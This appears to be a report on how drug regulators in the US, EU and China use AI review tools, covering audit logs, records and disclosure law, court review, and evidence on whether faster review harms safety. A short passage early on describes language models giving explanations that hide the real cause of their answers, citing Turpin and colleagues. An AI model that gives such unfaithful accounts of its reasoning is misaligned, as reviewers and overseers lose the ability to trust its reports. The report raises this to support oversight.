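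### Where a log is weak evidence

An entry showing that a reviewer clicked "accept" doesn't establish that they read anything. Page times help only by showing when someone can't have read a document. A reviewer who had a 300-page trial report open for five minutes, or one second per page, can't have read it, but one who had it open for five hours may have been away from their desk. The written reason in the sample record is better evidence, because someone who hadn't understood the footnote could hardly have written that the sachet may explain the lower impurity. A regulator can therefore ask for a short reason in the reviewer's own words wherever a mistake would be serious. It can also use planted errors to measure how thoroughly its staff read in general, though it still can't prove that a particular person read a particular page.

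The model's own explanation is even weaker evidence. Many tools can give a reason for a flag, but the model generates that reason in the same way as any other text, and it may have little to do with the calculation behind the flag. In *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Investigators can test a stated reason by changing the input. If the tool gives a footnote as the reason for flagging the bottle, they can delete the footnote and run the comparison several times. If the flag keeps appearing, the footnote didn't cause it. The record should therefore label such explanations as model output and never as the grounds for a decision, which the reviewer has to supply.

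Size is another problem. If each of the 4,087 marketing applications that NMPA approved in 2025 had produced 500 entries, the log for that year would have had about two million. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can read logs on this scale and call for software that summarises them and picks out anomalies. With simple searches, a supervisor could already list every case in which a reviewer accepted "no differences found" without opening either document, or every tool whose flags reviewers dismiss nine times out of ten. Nobody will ever read most entries, which is acceptable as long as people can find the relevant ones after something goes wrong.

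Reviewers who know that the software times and stores everything may leave pages open or make small edits to look thorough, or avoid overruling the tool. The last is the most harmful, and a badly designed form encourages it. If the software requires a written reason for every override but lets people accept with one click, agreeing with the tool is always less work and easier to defend later. Requiring a reason in both cases, at least for the findings that matter most, removes that bias.

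Ojewale and colleagues also warn that logs must not become an excuse for monitoring staff, and that access to the logs should itself be recorded. A regulator could keep page times out of performance appraisals and use them only for investigations or anonymous statistics. That would reduce the pressure but not remove it, because an investigation is what a nervous reviewer fears. No one knows yet how strong the effect is. Ojewale and colleagues built their program to show that such logging is feasible, and they leave it to future field experiments to test whether it changes how people behave.

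## Who can inspect the record

Even a complete log is little help to a rejected applicant or an injured patient if the regulator has deleted it or may keep it secret. If a regulator rejected the tablet in the stability example because the tool had misread a table, the company would want to see what the tool received. If the regulator approved the tablet and patients fell ill, their lawyers, an auditor or a parliamentary committee might want to see the same material. They would all have to rely on laws about records, licensing and public access, most of which are older than language models.

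### What US agencies have to keep

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to preserve records of their decisions. Agencies may destroy a record only under a schedule the National Archives has approved. The Archives explained how this applies to AI in a memo dated 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

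Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material becomes a federal record depends on what people do with it, such as relying on it in a decision, sharing it with colleagues or saving it in an agency system. A saved prompt that staff use for official purposes is probably a record. Using an AI platform does not in itself create one, so a search result that nobody acts on probably isn't a record. If an agency logs everything its employees do on their work computers, that log becomes a record if the agency uses it, for instance to investigate an employee.

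These tests work better for a draft than for an answer such as "2 differences found". If a reviewer stops reading because of that answer, there is a good case for counting it as a record, but the reviewer may well see it as a search that produced nothing useful.

The U.S. National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" federal record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. FDA could therefore lawfully destroy an AI-written draft on the day the reviewer signs the final report. The rule sets a minimum, and FDA may keep drafts for longer if it decides that it needs them. In *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, the National Archives of Australia asks agencies to use risk to decide which outputs, prompts and sources to keep. That would be a better rule for drug reviews, where harm can appear years later.

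FDA's tool Elsa stores more information than the agency's announcements suggested. According to FDA's *PTA / PIA* (2025), a September privacy assessment, Elsa stores users' prompts, the text it extracts from uploaded documents and the model's answers. The list of stored information doesn't mention which model gave each answer, although Elsa was using both Claude Sonnet and Gemini at the time.

FDA makes users responsible for recognising which of their chats are federal records, and users cannot see one another's prompts. FDA said it could keep audit logs for six years and was keeping some other material indefinitely until it settled on a retention schedule. The assessment describes Elsa before FDA connected it to the agency's data through HALO. FDA had promised to update the assessment before making any such connection that changed the privacy risks.

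### What an applicant can see and contest

Applicants may find it hard to identify and contest AI-generated findings, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA advances AI-powered review of medical product applications*. They can still always contest the conclusion, because all three jurisdictions require the regulator to give reasons.

When FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends a complete response letter that describes the deficiencies. The company can correct them, appeal to more senior FDA officials or ask for a formal hearing. An appeal inside FDA relies on the administrative file. FDA regulations require this file to contain the reviews and memoranda behind a decision, the recommendations of the employees responsible, and any significant disagreements among them. The regulations do not mention prompts or search results. If software misread the stability table,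 the letter would contain the wrong number but probably not its origin.

EU applicants see more of the reasoning before the decision, because EMA sends them the assessors' reports during the procedure. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives them access to their own file, within the limits of confidentiality. An applicant can ask EMA's committee to re-examine a negative opinion, and the committee must then appoint different lead assessors. This provides a fresh human check only if the new assessors read the company's pages rather than the same faulty extract.

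In China, NMPA's AI Opinions are a policy document for regulators and give applicants no rights to see records, receive reasons or appeal. These rights come from binding law. The Administrative Licensing Law requires regulators to give reasons in a written refusal and tell the applicant how to challenge it. The drug registration rules require the review centre to explain a negative conclusion, consider the applicant's objection and, if they still disagree, consult an expert panel.

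A Chinese applicant can also apply for administrative reconsideration, a formal review of the decision by an administrative body. The applicant may then inspect and copy the evidence the regulator submits, except for material such as state secrets and other companies' trade secrets. The applicant would have a good argument for seeing a tool's output if NMPA relied on it as evidence, but if NMPA submitted only the signed assessment, the applicant would first have to find out that a tool was used.

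### What a court examines

US courts generally judge a decision on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. The agency compiles this record and usually leaves out internal drafts and discussions. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has held that such deliberative documents do not belong in the record, and Elsa's logs would probably be left out for the same reason. A judge can look beyond the record if there is strong evidence of bad faith, but a mistake such as misreading a footnote does not qualify.

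A company can often prove an omission without the log. Its dossier is part of the record, so the company can show the judge the footnote on page 14 and point out that FDA did not address it in its reasons. US courts can overturn a decision if the agency failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The log would show why FDA missed the footnote, which matters more to whoever has to repair the tool than to the judge.

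In the EU, a company can challenge the Commission's decision before the General Court. Since a 1991 ruling in a case brought by the Technical University of Munich, judges have checked whether the authority examined everything relevant "carefully and impartially", though they do not redo a complex scientific assessment. An assessor who relied on a summary and never opened the trial report might fail that test. The Court can order parties to produce documents, so it could ask for a log if the company gave it good grounds.

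Chinese law gives the regulator the strongest reason to keep a log. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, the regulator has to prove that its decision was lawful and submit the evidence it relied on. If it submits no evidence by the deadline and has no good reason, the court treats the decision as having none. NMPA could not strengthen its evidence by running the tool again after a company had sued. This protects applicants more than patients, since a company has no reason to challenge an approval that rests on a mistake in its favour.

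### Auditors and legislatures

Auditors and legislatures can usually see more of the record than applicants can, and they can look for patterns across many applications. In the United States, the health department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, have statutory rights to see agency records. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) explicitly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A congressional committee could therefore ask how often reviewers accepted a "no problems found" result without opening the document, although an agency may resist or negotiate over disclosing internal deliberations.

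The European Court of Auditors can demand the documents it needs to audit EMA's spending and performance. The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration and can inspect EMA's files, including ones the public cannot see. The European Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry. However, assessors do much of their work on national agencies' computers, so investigators might have to ask Sweden or Spain for a log that EMA never received.

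China's National Audit Office can examine how regulators spend public money, supervisory commissions investigate misconduct by officials, and the National People's Congress can inspect how authorities carry out a law. Their powers do not depend on the Opinions, but they will find only the records that the regulator has kept.

### What the public can read

US law requires FDA to publish its review documents within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The documents summarize each discipline's conclusions and describe any disagreements and how the team resolved them. The law treats a scientific review as the reviewer's own work and forbids changing it once it is final. Treating a review as the reviewer's own work fits poorly when a language model drafted the text, and the law does not require FDA to mark which sentences came from a tool.

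Since July 2025, FDA has also published complete response letters, MeriTalk reports. Researchers can now compare these letters for signs of a faulty tool, such as the same odd request to several companies. On 24 November 2026, the health department (HHS) put tens of thousands of records from FDA and its other agencies on a single searchable site. The response letters give FDA's reasons for a decision but leave out the preparatory work, so an error that led a reviewer to overlook a danger does not show up in them.

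People can request unpublished records under FOIA, but two exemptions would block much of an AI log. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which could include an extract from a manufacturing section given to the model. Exemption 5 covers internal communications, including drafts and advice exchanged before a decision. An agency must still release any parts it can reasonably separate from exempt material, and it may generally withhold the exempt material only if it foresees harm from disclosure. FDA could probably withhold a draft summary, but it would have a weaker case for withholding the tool's name or the date it ran.

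FOIA has its own test of what counts as an agency record, so a chat log that does not count as a record under National Archives rules might still be subject to a request while it exists. In one National Archives example, staff who use AI to search for requested documents keep their prompts because the agency may later have to explain the search to a court.

EMA publishes an assessment report for each medicine its committee recommends, after removing commercially confidential information, and also publishes information on refusals. Anyone in the EU can request other documents under Regulation 1049/2001. EMA may refuse a request if release would seriously undermine its decision-making, or if it would harm commercial interests and there is no overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that companies cannot simply presume that their clinical study reports are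 confidential, so people can already use EU law to obtain some of the evidence behind a decision. National laws govern requests to the national agencies.

China's Drug Administration Law requires NMPA to publish the conclusions and basis of its review when it approves a drug. The rules on open government information provide less access to logs, because they let authorities withhold discussion records and working drafts. Since May 2026, the undisclosed trial data behind certain approvals, including those of drugs with new chemical ingredients, have also been protected for up to six years, according to CMS's *China Releases Comprehensively Revised Implementing Provisions of Drug Administration Law*. During that time, other companies need consent to use the data to support their own applications. NMPA would therefore have to remove any such data from a log before releasing it.

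### Whether drug review is "high-impact" in the United States

The White House budget office (OMB) places extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), its director defined this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on certain interests, including human health and safety. Approving a drug clearly has such an effect, so AI used in drug review meets the definition if its output is a principal basis for the approval.

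Vought lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and drug review is not among them. The nearest entries cover patient diagnosis and treatment, the medical functions of devices, and mechanisms for food safety. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency still has to apply the definition of high-impact to each use. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

Drug review as a whole is therefore not automatically high-impact, but some uses of AI within it probably are. If Elsa finds a page and the reviewer reads it, the judgement is based on the page. A safety summary looks much more like a principal basis if the reviewer accepts it without reading the underlying tables. A result of "No differences found" is harder to classify, though Vought recognises that AI can create risks when it "silently declines to take an action", which describes a missed warning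 well.

Software that decides who reviews which application is a minor tool, but it may qualify more easily. The presumed list includes decisions on the terms of federal employment, such as reassigning workers to new tasks or teams, and the software might fall under this entry. The entry protects employees and is unrelated to the safety of the drug.

For high-impact uses, an agency has to test the tool before deployment, monitor it and train its users. It also has to write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone who was not involved in developing the tool, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Where appropriate, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must be able to get a human review and to appeal. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. Agencies have to publish summaries of these waivers, and of decisions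 that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

An applicant could not enforce any of this, because Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. Publication is a more realistic check. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring these uses into compliance, and the deadline led some to change their disclosures, according to FedScoop.

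HHS listed about 450 uses of AI for 2025 and classed most as not high-impact, including some it had first presumed to be high-impact, as The Pharma Letter's *US health agency ramps up AI use as transparency gaps persist* (2026) reports. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems across the federal government and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then reclassified. Some of these decisions may be sound, but outsiders can't judge them without the reasons. Many fields in the HHS inventory are blank, and only one entry shows where to find the privacy assessment, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*.

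A second set of rules applies to language models whatever their impact. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to give users, by 11 March 2026, a way to report outputs that violate its principles, one of which is truthfulness. A reviewer could arguably use this channel to report an invented study. The memo does not require agencies to publish the reports, and it lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

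### Whether the EU AI Act binds regulators

The EU AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, but its strictest duties cover only high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

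A tool that summarises dossiers for an assessor fits neither description. It isn't a medical device, because nobody uses it to diagnose or treat a patient. The entry on essential services covers tools that authorities use to decide whether individuals qualify for public benefits, whereas a drug applicant is normally a company seeking permission to sell a product. The Act's articles on automatic logs (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) therefore do not bind regulators when they use such a tool. The duty on users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months and the right of affected people to an explanation do not apply either.

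The assignment tool may be the exception, as in the United States. Annex III includes software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal characteristics. A tool that matched applications to assessors by discipline and workload would probably not be covered, but one that used assessors' past speed or error rate could be. In that case, the regulator would need logs and human oversight for the software that chooses the assessor, but not for the software that summarises the drug's side effects.

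The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. These dates will make little difference to dossier review unless the EU extends the list of high-risk uses.

A smaller duty in Article 50 may matter sooner. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. EMA's public assessment reports inform the public about medicines, but its staff would normally review them and take responsibility for them, so a report largely drafted by a model could be published without that disclosure.

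### What regulators demand of companies

FDA's regulation 21 CFR Part 11, from 1997, covers electronic records that other FDA rules require companies to keep. It requires validated systems and a secure, time-stamped audit trail that shows who created, changed or deleted an entry without hiding the earlier version. FDA inspectors may examine and copy the trail. Since 2003, FDA has used its discretion in enforcing some of these requirements, including the one on audit trails, so companies face less strict enforcement than the text implies.

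The EU's manufacturing rules contain a similar annex on computerised systems, Annex 11. In July 2025 the European Commission published a stricter version for comment, together with a new Annex 22 on AI. Under the draft of Annex 22, manufacturers should not use language models for critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may use them for less critical work if a qualified person checks the output. The final text may differ.

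FDA and EMA also published ten joint, non-binding principles in January 2026 for companies that use AI to produce or analyse evidence about drugs. Zhang, Li and Fu (2026), in *Interpretation of the Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, read the principle on documentation as calling for records detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce a model's training and validation. In its Opinions, China's NMPA promises companies technical guides on electronic trial records and the validation of computer systems, but does not define the contents of its own review record.

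| Subject | What regulators ask of companies | What applies to regulators' own review tools |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Who created, changed or deleted each entry, and when (Part 11) | China: every step leaves a trace, with no list of contents. FDA: Elsa stores prompts, extracts and answers |
| Retention | At least as long as the record it belongs to (Part 11) | US: a draft may go once the signed report exists |
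| Testing | Validation for the intended use (Part 11, Annex 11) | US: compulsory for high-impact uses. China: standards promised |
| Language models | Not for critical manufacturing tasks (draft Annex 22) | No similar ban in the three jurisdictions |
| Outside inspection | Regulators may examine the trail | Auditors may, but applicants generally see only the reasons |

### Whether regulators should meet the same standard

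The best argument for holding regulators to the same rules as companies is that dropping a footnote about a drying sachet can do patients the same harm whichever side's software does it. When a company's software makes that error, an inspector can demand the audit trail and ask who checked the table. Regulators also know how to run systems with audit trails, having inspected them for years. And a company will find it hard to accept a finding based on an unvalidated tool when the regulator would reject the company's data for relying on one.

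Regulators can reply that companies profit from favourable data and may be tempted to change them. Audit trails exist partly to expose such fraud. A reviewer has less to gain from a false entry. The company's dossier also survives as an independent source, so someone can repeat the review from the original pages, whereas a factory's lost test result may be gone for good. Regulators also answer to courts, auditors and legislatures in ways that companies do not.

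That argument is convincing about fraud but much less so about mistakes. Repeating a review takes months, and nobody will order it without first suspecting an error. Without a log, a regulator that discovers a faulty PDF reader cannot tell which of its thousands of past applications the reader processed. Courts rarely help either, because the company that benefited from the error will not sue.

A better objection is that these safeguards could hinder review. Full validation after every model update could keep reviewers on outdated software, and requiring a signature for each trivial search would waste their time. If applicants could read every prompt, reviewers might hesitate to ask a tool the blunt question "Is this company hiding something?", and companies could learn which passages the software tends to miss.

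Most of these drawbacks come from treating every use alike or from publishing the log, and a regulator can avoid both. It could apply the company standard to any output that supports a signed assessment or leads a reviewer to leave material unread, and keep lighter records for emails and meeting notes. It could show the full log only to auditors and courts, and tell the applicant which tool and version it used and which of the applicant's pages the tool failed to read. The list of failed pages would let the company in the stability example point to the missing footnote before the decision, without revealing the reviewer's thinking.

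The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) has called for rules that leave the final say on FDA's "algorithmic-informed" decisions to people who understand the risks. Such a rule needs a record, because without one the agency cannot show that the person who signed a decision knew which evidence the software had left out.

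## What faster review gains and risks

Testing AI tools, checking their output and keeping records take staff time, which regulators accept largely because they hope AI will make reviews faster. Speed matters because a regulator can fail patients by delaying or refusing a product that would have helped them, as well as by approving one that is harmful or doesn't work. The Mercatus Center, a US think tank that favours lighter regulation, adds that strict regulation may also lead companies to develop fewer new drugs in the long term.

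### Who bears each error

If reviewers approve a bad drug, it may injure some of the people who take it or keep them from a treatment that works. If reviewers take too long to approve a good drug, people who are ill go without it in the meantime, and the company loses sales.

A regulator could become too cautious because doctors can often identify a patient whose liver failed after taking an approved drug, while nobody can name the patients who would have lived if the regulator had approved a drug two months sooner. But *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) describes pressure to approve drugs. The public sees the number of approvals at once, while side effects may take years to appear, and companies and patient groups usually argue for approval.

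An AI tool may contribute to a wrong approval by dropping a footnote, or hold up a good product by misreading a table.

The value of faster review depends on the drug. Suppose a new drug would prevent 100 deaths a month, and AI brings the decision forward by a month and a half. That saves 150 lives if the drug is good. Suppose also that a dangerous drug would cause 100 deaths a month for two years before the regulator withdrew it, or 2,400 in all. Faster review then does more good than harm if it raises the chance of approving a dangerous drug by less than about 6 percentage points (150 / 2,400). If patients already have a similar drug and the new one would prevent only 10 more deaths a month, the limit falls to about 0.6 points.

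### Tasks, working hours and time to decision

Officials have made several claims about faster work, and these claims measure different things. Most are about AI tools, but in June 2025 FDA also announced a voucher programme to shorten the whole review of selected drugs.

| Claim | What it measures | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, FDA: review tasks fell from three days to minutes | Unnamed tasks | An AI tool did the work |
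| Makary, FDA: certain document checks fell from two or three days to six minutes | One kind of task | Elsa did the work |
| FDA officials: staff used to spend about half their time gathering information | Reviewers' hours before the tool, not a saving | Elsa and HALO are meant to reduce them |
| Beijing: shorter handling of Class II device licences | Time to decision, without a figure | None mentioned |
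| Fujian: technical review of some major drug changes to fall from 200 working days to 60 | Time for one stage, as a target | None mentioned |
| FDA vouchers: review to fall from 10–12 months to 1–2 | Time to decision after the final submission, as a target | None mentioned |

The AI claims in the table all concern tasks or hours, and none of the claims about how soon companies get a decision cite AI as a cause. Saving three days on a single task hardly changes the date of the decision, because three days is only 1.5% of a 200-working-day review.

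Suppose a review takes ten months, and tools triple the speed of work that fills 30% of it. That work shrinks from three months to one, so the review takes eight months. If the added checking costs 5% of the original time, or half a month, the review takes eight and a half. In general,

new time = old time × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s* + *c*)

Here *f* is the share of the review that the tools speed up, *s* is how many times faster that work becomes, and *c* is the time spent checking as a share of the original review time. In the example, 10 × (1 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 8.5.

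Makary's claim implies that a check became 160 to 240 times faster, assuming eight-hour days. But even if tools did the whole 30% at that speed, the review would still take just over seven months before any human checking, because the other 70% wouldn't change. If that checking took 20% of the original review time, tripling the speed of the 30% would save nothing.

The formula also holds only if the rest of the review is waiting for the faster work, which often isn't the case. If a chemist finishes a month early but the physicians are still waiting for the company to answer questions about a trial, the decision comes no sooner, though the chemist has saved hours and can start on another application. A regulator can truthfully report a large saving in hours while patients wait as long as before.

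### Approvals just before a deadline

Regulators worked under time pressure long before they had language models. A 1992 US law let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to pay for more staff, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that FDA approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. In their first analysis, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. FDA officials disputed the result. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*, Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, but said that FDA had missed many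 too. In his revised analysis, the rate for the other drugs rose to 5%, but the near-deadline drugs still had more problems.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to a longer period and again found that approvals piled up just before the deadline, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. It suggests that deadlines do the most damage in the last stage of a review, when staff settle the label and the plan for managing risks. If so, tools that save time on searching and comparing could improve safety by leaving more time for that stage.

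The same researchers explain that an agency might rush because everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty, such as a smaller budget, comes quickly. The damage to the agency's reputation from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years. They note that deadlines could still do more good than harm if patients receive drugs much sooner.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the 2012 result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found clear errors in the data and said that the analysis left out obvious factors that could affect safety. When they corrected the data and added such factors, the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. As an FDA economist, Nardinelli had an interest in defending the agency's reviews, but Carpenter also had an interest in defending his own findings. The dispute leaves it uncertain whether US review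 deadlines lead to later safety problems.

Even a solid link between near-deadline approval and later problems wouldn't prove that haste caused them, because difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more problems. Suppose 10% of difficult drugs and 3% of simple ones cause problems, however long the review takes. If difficult drugs make up 80% of near-deadline approvals but only 20% of other approvals, the problem rates are 8.6% and 4.4%. The near-deadline rate is almost double, even though haste had no effect.

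Cohen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at the time of year when drugs were approved. A difficult application might well take until its own deadline to review, but there is no obvious reason for that review to finish in December. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with the 8.3% that an even spread would give. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but not before Lunar New Year in the United States or before Thanksgiving in the Asian countries. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators hurry to finish pending reviews before a natural break, even where no rule requires it.

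Drugs from these surges had more reports of side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths in the more detailed US data. The researchers checked several other explanations and found that December drugs weren't more novel and that US companies hadn't timed their applications to get a December decision. The link also held when the analysis adjusted for the disease, market size and priority status.

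This is stronger evidence that rushing reviews can do harm, but it still has gaps. Doctors and patients don't report every side effect, and popular drugs get more reports because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues estimate very roughly that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs earlier, so they call the overall effect on welfare unclear. But they point out that even a regulator that is too cautious in general has no reason to be less cautious only in December.

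### Faster approval on less evidence

Some programmes make drugs available sooner by requiring less evidence before approval. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm later that patients live longer or feel better. Safety problems after such an approval may come from having less evidence, even if reviewers had enough time to read it.

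*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs that FDA granted accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), though most of these actions were milder than a reader might assume from that total.

| Later FDA action | Drugs, out of 52 |
|---|---|
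| New warnings or precautions | 33 |
| New boxed warning | 6 |
| Safety communication | 4 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 2 |

A drug can appear in more than one row. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with standard approval, so the 69% doesn't show that the fast route made drugs more dangerous. Mooghali and colleagues cite earlier research in which drugs from FDA's expedited programmes had safety actions more often than others. But regulators also find more problems when they look more closely. Of the 13 drugs for which FDA had required a follow-up study that examined safety, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 drugs without that requirement.

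*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found a similar pattern in 214 drugs for rare diseases, most of which had been through at least one expedited programme. About 69% later had a safety-related label change, and 14.5% had a severe event, which the study defined to include boxed warnings and suspensions. FDA withdrew none of them for safety reasons. Trials in rare diseases are small, so new safety problems are likely to emerge after approval even when the review was slow and careful.

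Reading the dossier faster or more closely can't reveal a side effect that the trials were too short to detect, because that requires observing patients for longer. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compared early and updated reports of the same cancer trials and found that the early ones tended to understate how harmful a drug was relative to the alternative. Even an accurate AI summary of an early report will therefore tend to understate the harm too.

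Counting withdrawals isn't a practical way to find out whether AI makes reviews less safe. *How safe are new drugs?* found that about 4.2% of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, with no change over the four five-year periods. Reports of side effects grew much faster than prescriptions, so monitoring may have improved while review became less strict. The withdrawal rate alone can't show whether that happened.

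There are also too few drug approvals to show quickly whether AI changes the withdrawal rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in withdrawals from 4% to 8%, a regulator would need about 550 drugs reviewed with AI and 550 without. Cohen and colleagues' figures for FDA imply 60 to 90 approvals a year, so each group would take six to nine years to collect, and the withdrawals would take more years to appear. A regulator will learn much sooner by measuring how many known deficiencies its staff and tools miss in old dossiers.

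### FDA's priority vouchers

FDA tried a far larger cut in review time with the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. A company with a voucher could expect a decision one to two months after its final submission, instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, it had to send the manufacturing section and the draft label at least 60 days before the rest. A team of physicians and scientists would read the clinical material in advance, then meet for one day to discuss it.

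Part of the time saved therefore comes from counting from a later date. If FDA decides two months after the final submission, its chemists may have had the manufacturing section for four months. The rest has to come from moving voucher drugs ahead of others, putting more people on them or doing less work.

Neither the announcement nor later reports credit AI with the speed. TechTarget's *FDA voucher program expedites high-need drug approvals* noted in June 2025 that FDA hadn't directly connected Elsa to the programme, although the agency launched both that month. Some reviewers may have used Elsa on a voucher drug, but that wouldn't show how much time it saved.

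Reviewers' accounts suggest that some of the speed came from doing less. According to PBS, managers told staff working on an anti-obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said that a review in one to two months "just does not have scientific precedent" and that FDA lacked the resources to do it in the usual detail. RAPS reported that officials worried the programme might be illegal and might discard the agency's scientific standards. Sara Brenner, then FDA's second-in-command, had promised at the launch that the process would cut no corners on safety.

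Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre in 2025, called the emphasis on speed "sophomoric" in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026). He thought the programme should aim for efficiency. AI tools can make reviewers more efficient by sparing them a second search for the same table, but they can also help hurried reviewers save time by not reading it.

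Political appointees also became involved in individual reviews. In June 2026, BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* reported on an official memo confirming that a former acting head of the drug centre had interfered in the review of Tzield, a diabetes drug. Any safety problems with voucher drugs could therefore come from political pressure as well as speed.

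The most detailed account of the results is a November 2026 Reuters report, published in French as *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*. Citing six sources and internal documents, Wingrove and Abutaleb reported that FDA had given vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. The agency had issued no new vouchers since Makary left in May, and the council of political appointees that oversaw the reviews had stopped working. One source said companies could still apply but nothing happened to their applications.

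The government disputes that the programme is over. A health department spokeswoman told Reuters that the pilot was continuing and that FDA was using comments from a public hearing to refine it. FDA told BioSpace that career staff were still evaluating the drugs that already had vouchers (*FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*). The two accounts are compatible if FDA is finishing existing reviews without admitting new drugs. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* adds that the nine products still in the programme may return to the standard timetable.

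Patients who needed one of the 12 approved drugs may have benefited greatly from getting it eight months sooner. It is far too early to know whether the faster review made the drugs less safe. If each drug has a 4% chance of eventual withdrawal, the chance that FDA withdraws none of the 12 is 61%. If haste doubled the risk to 8%, that chance would still be 37%, so even many years without a withdrawal would be weak evidence that the faster review was safe.

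The programme may also have delayed drugs without vouchers. Bloomberg Government's *FDA’s New Fast Drug Review Plan Comes With Trade-Offs for Pharma* warned that the offices doing the fast reviews had lost many staff, which could affect decisions on other drugs. If six reviewers leave their usual work for two months to finish one application early, patients wait longer for the other drugs those reviewers were assessing.

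### Fewer reviewers and more tools

The FDA gave its staff AI tools in 2025, the same year in which it says it lost one-fifth of its review staff (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). Newsday reported that the drug centre lost nearly 20% of its staff through layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations. Staff at the centre said the push for faster approvals added to anxiety and confusion.

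Staffing has been slow to recover. Hiring picked up in late 2025, but more people still left than joined (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA's Drugs, Biologics Centers See Increased Hiring*). By June 2026 FDA wanted to hire about 2,200 people after losing more than 3,000, and about 600 were going through clearance, according to BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year's DOGE cuts*. Michael Davis, who heads the drug centre, said its staff were now leaving no faster than they had historically. Karim Mikhail, who heads the centre for biological products, said FDA was lending experts from one team to another to fill gaps.

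In November FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs. A lawyer who spoke to Bilodeau didn't expect the shortage to end soon, and BioSpace described slow hiring and low morale. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that Brenner, who had defended the vouchers, was taking over from Kyle Diamantas. Some analysts now expect FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

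FDA maintains that AI informs its staff's work and doesn't replace them. Nobody has shown that the agency cut reviewers because it had Elsa, and most of the losses came from a government-wide reduction that began before Elsa launched. But a tool can replace people without anyone announcing it. If a team of ten loses two reviewers and still meets its deadlines with Elsa, a manager under budget pressure may never fill the two posts.

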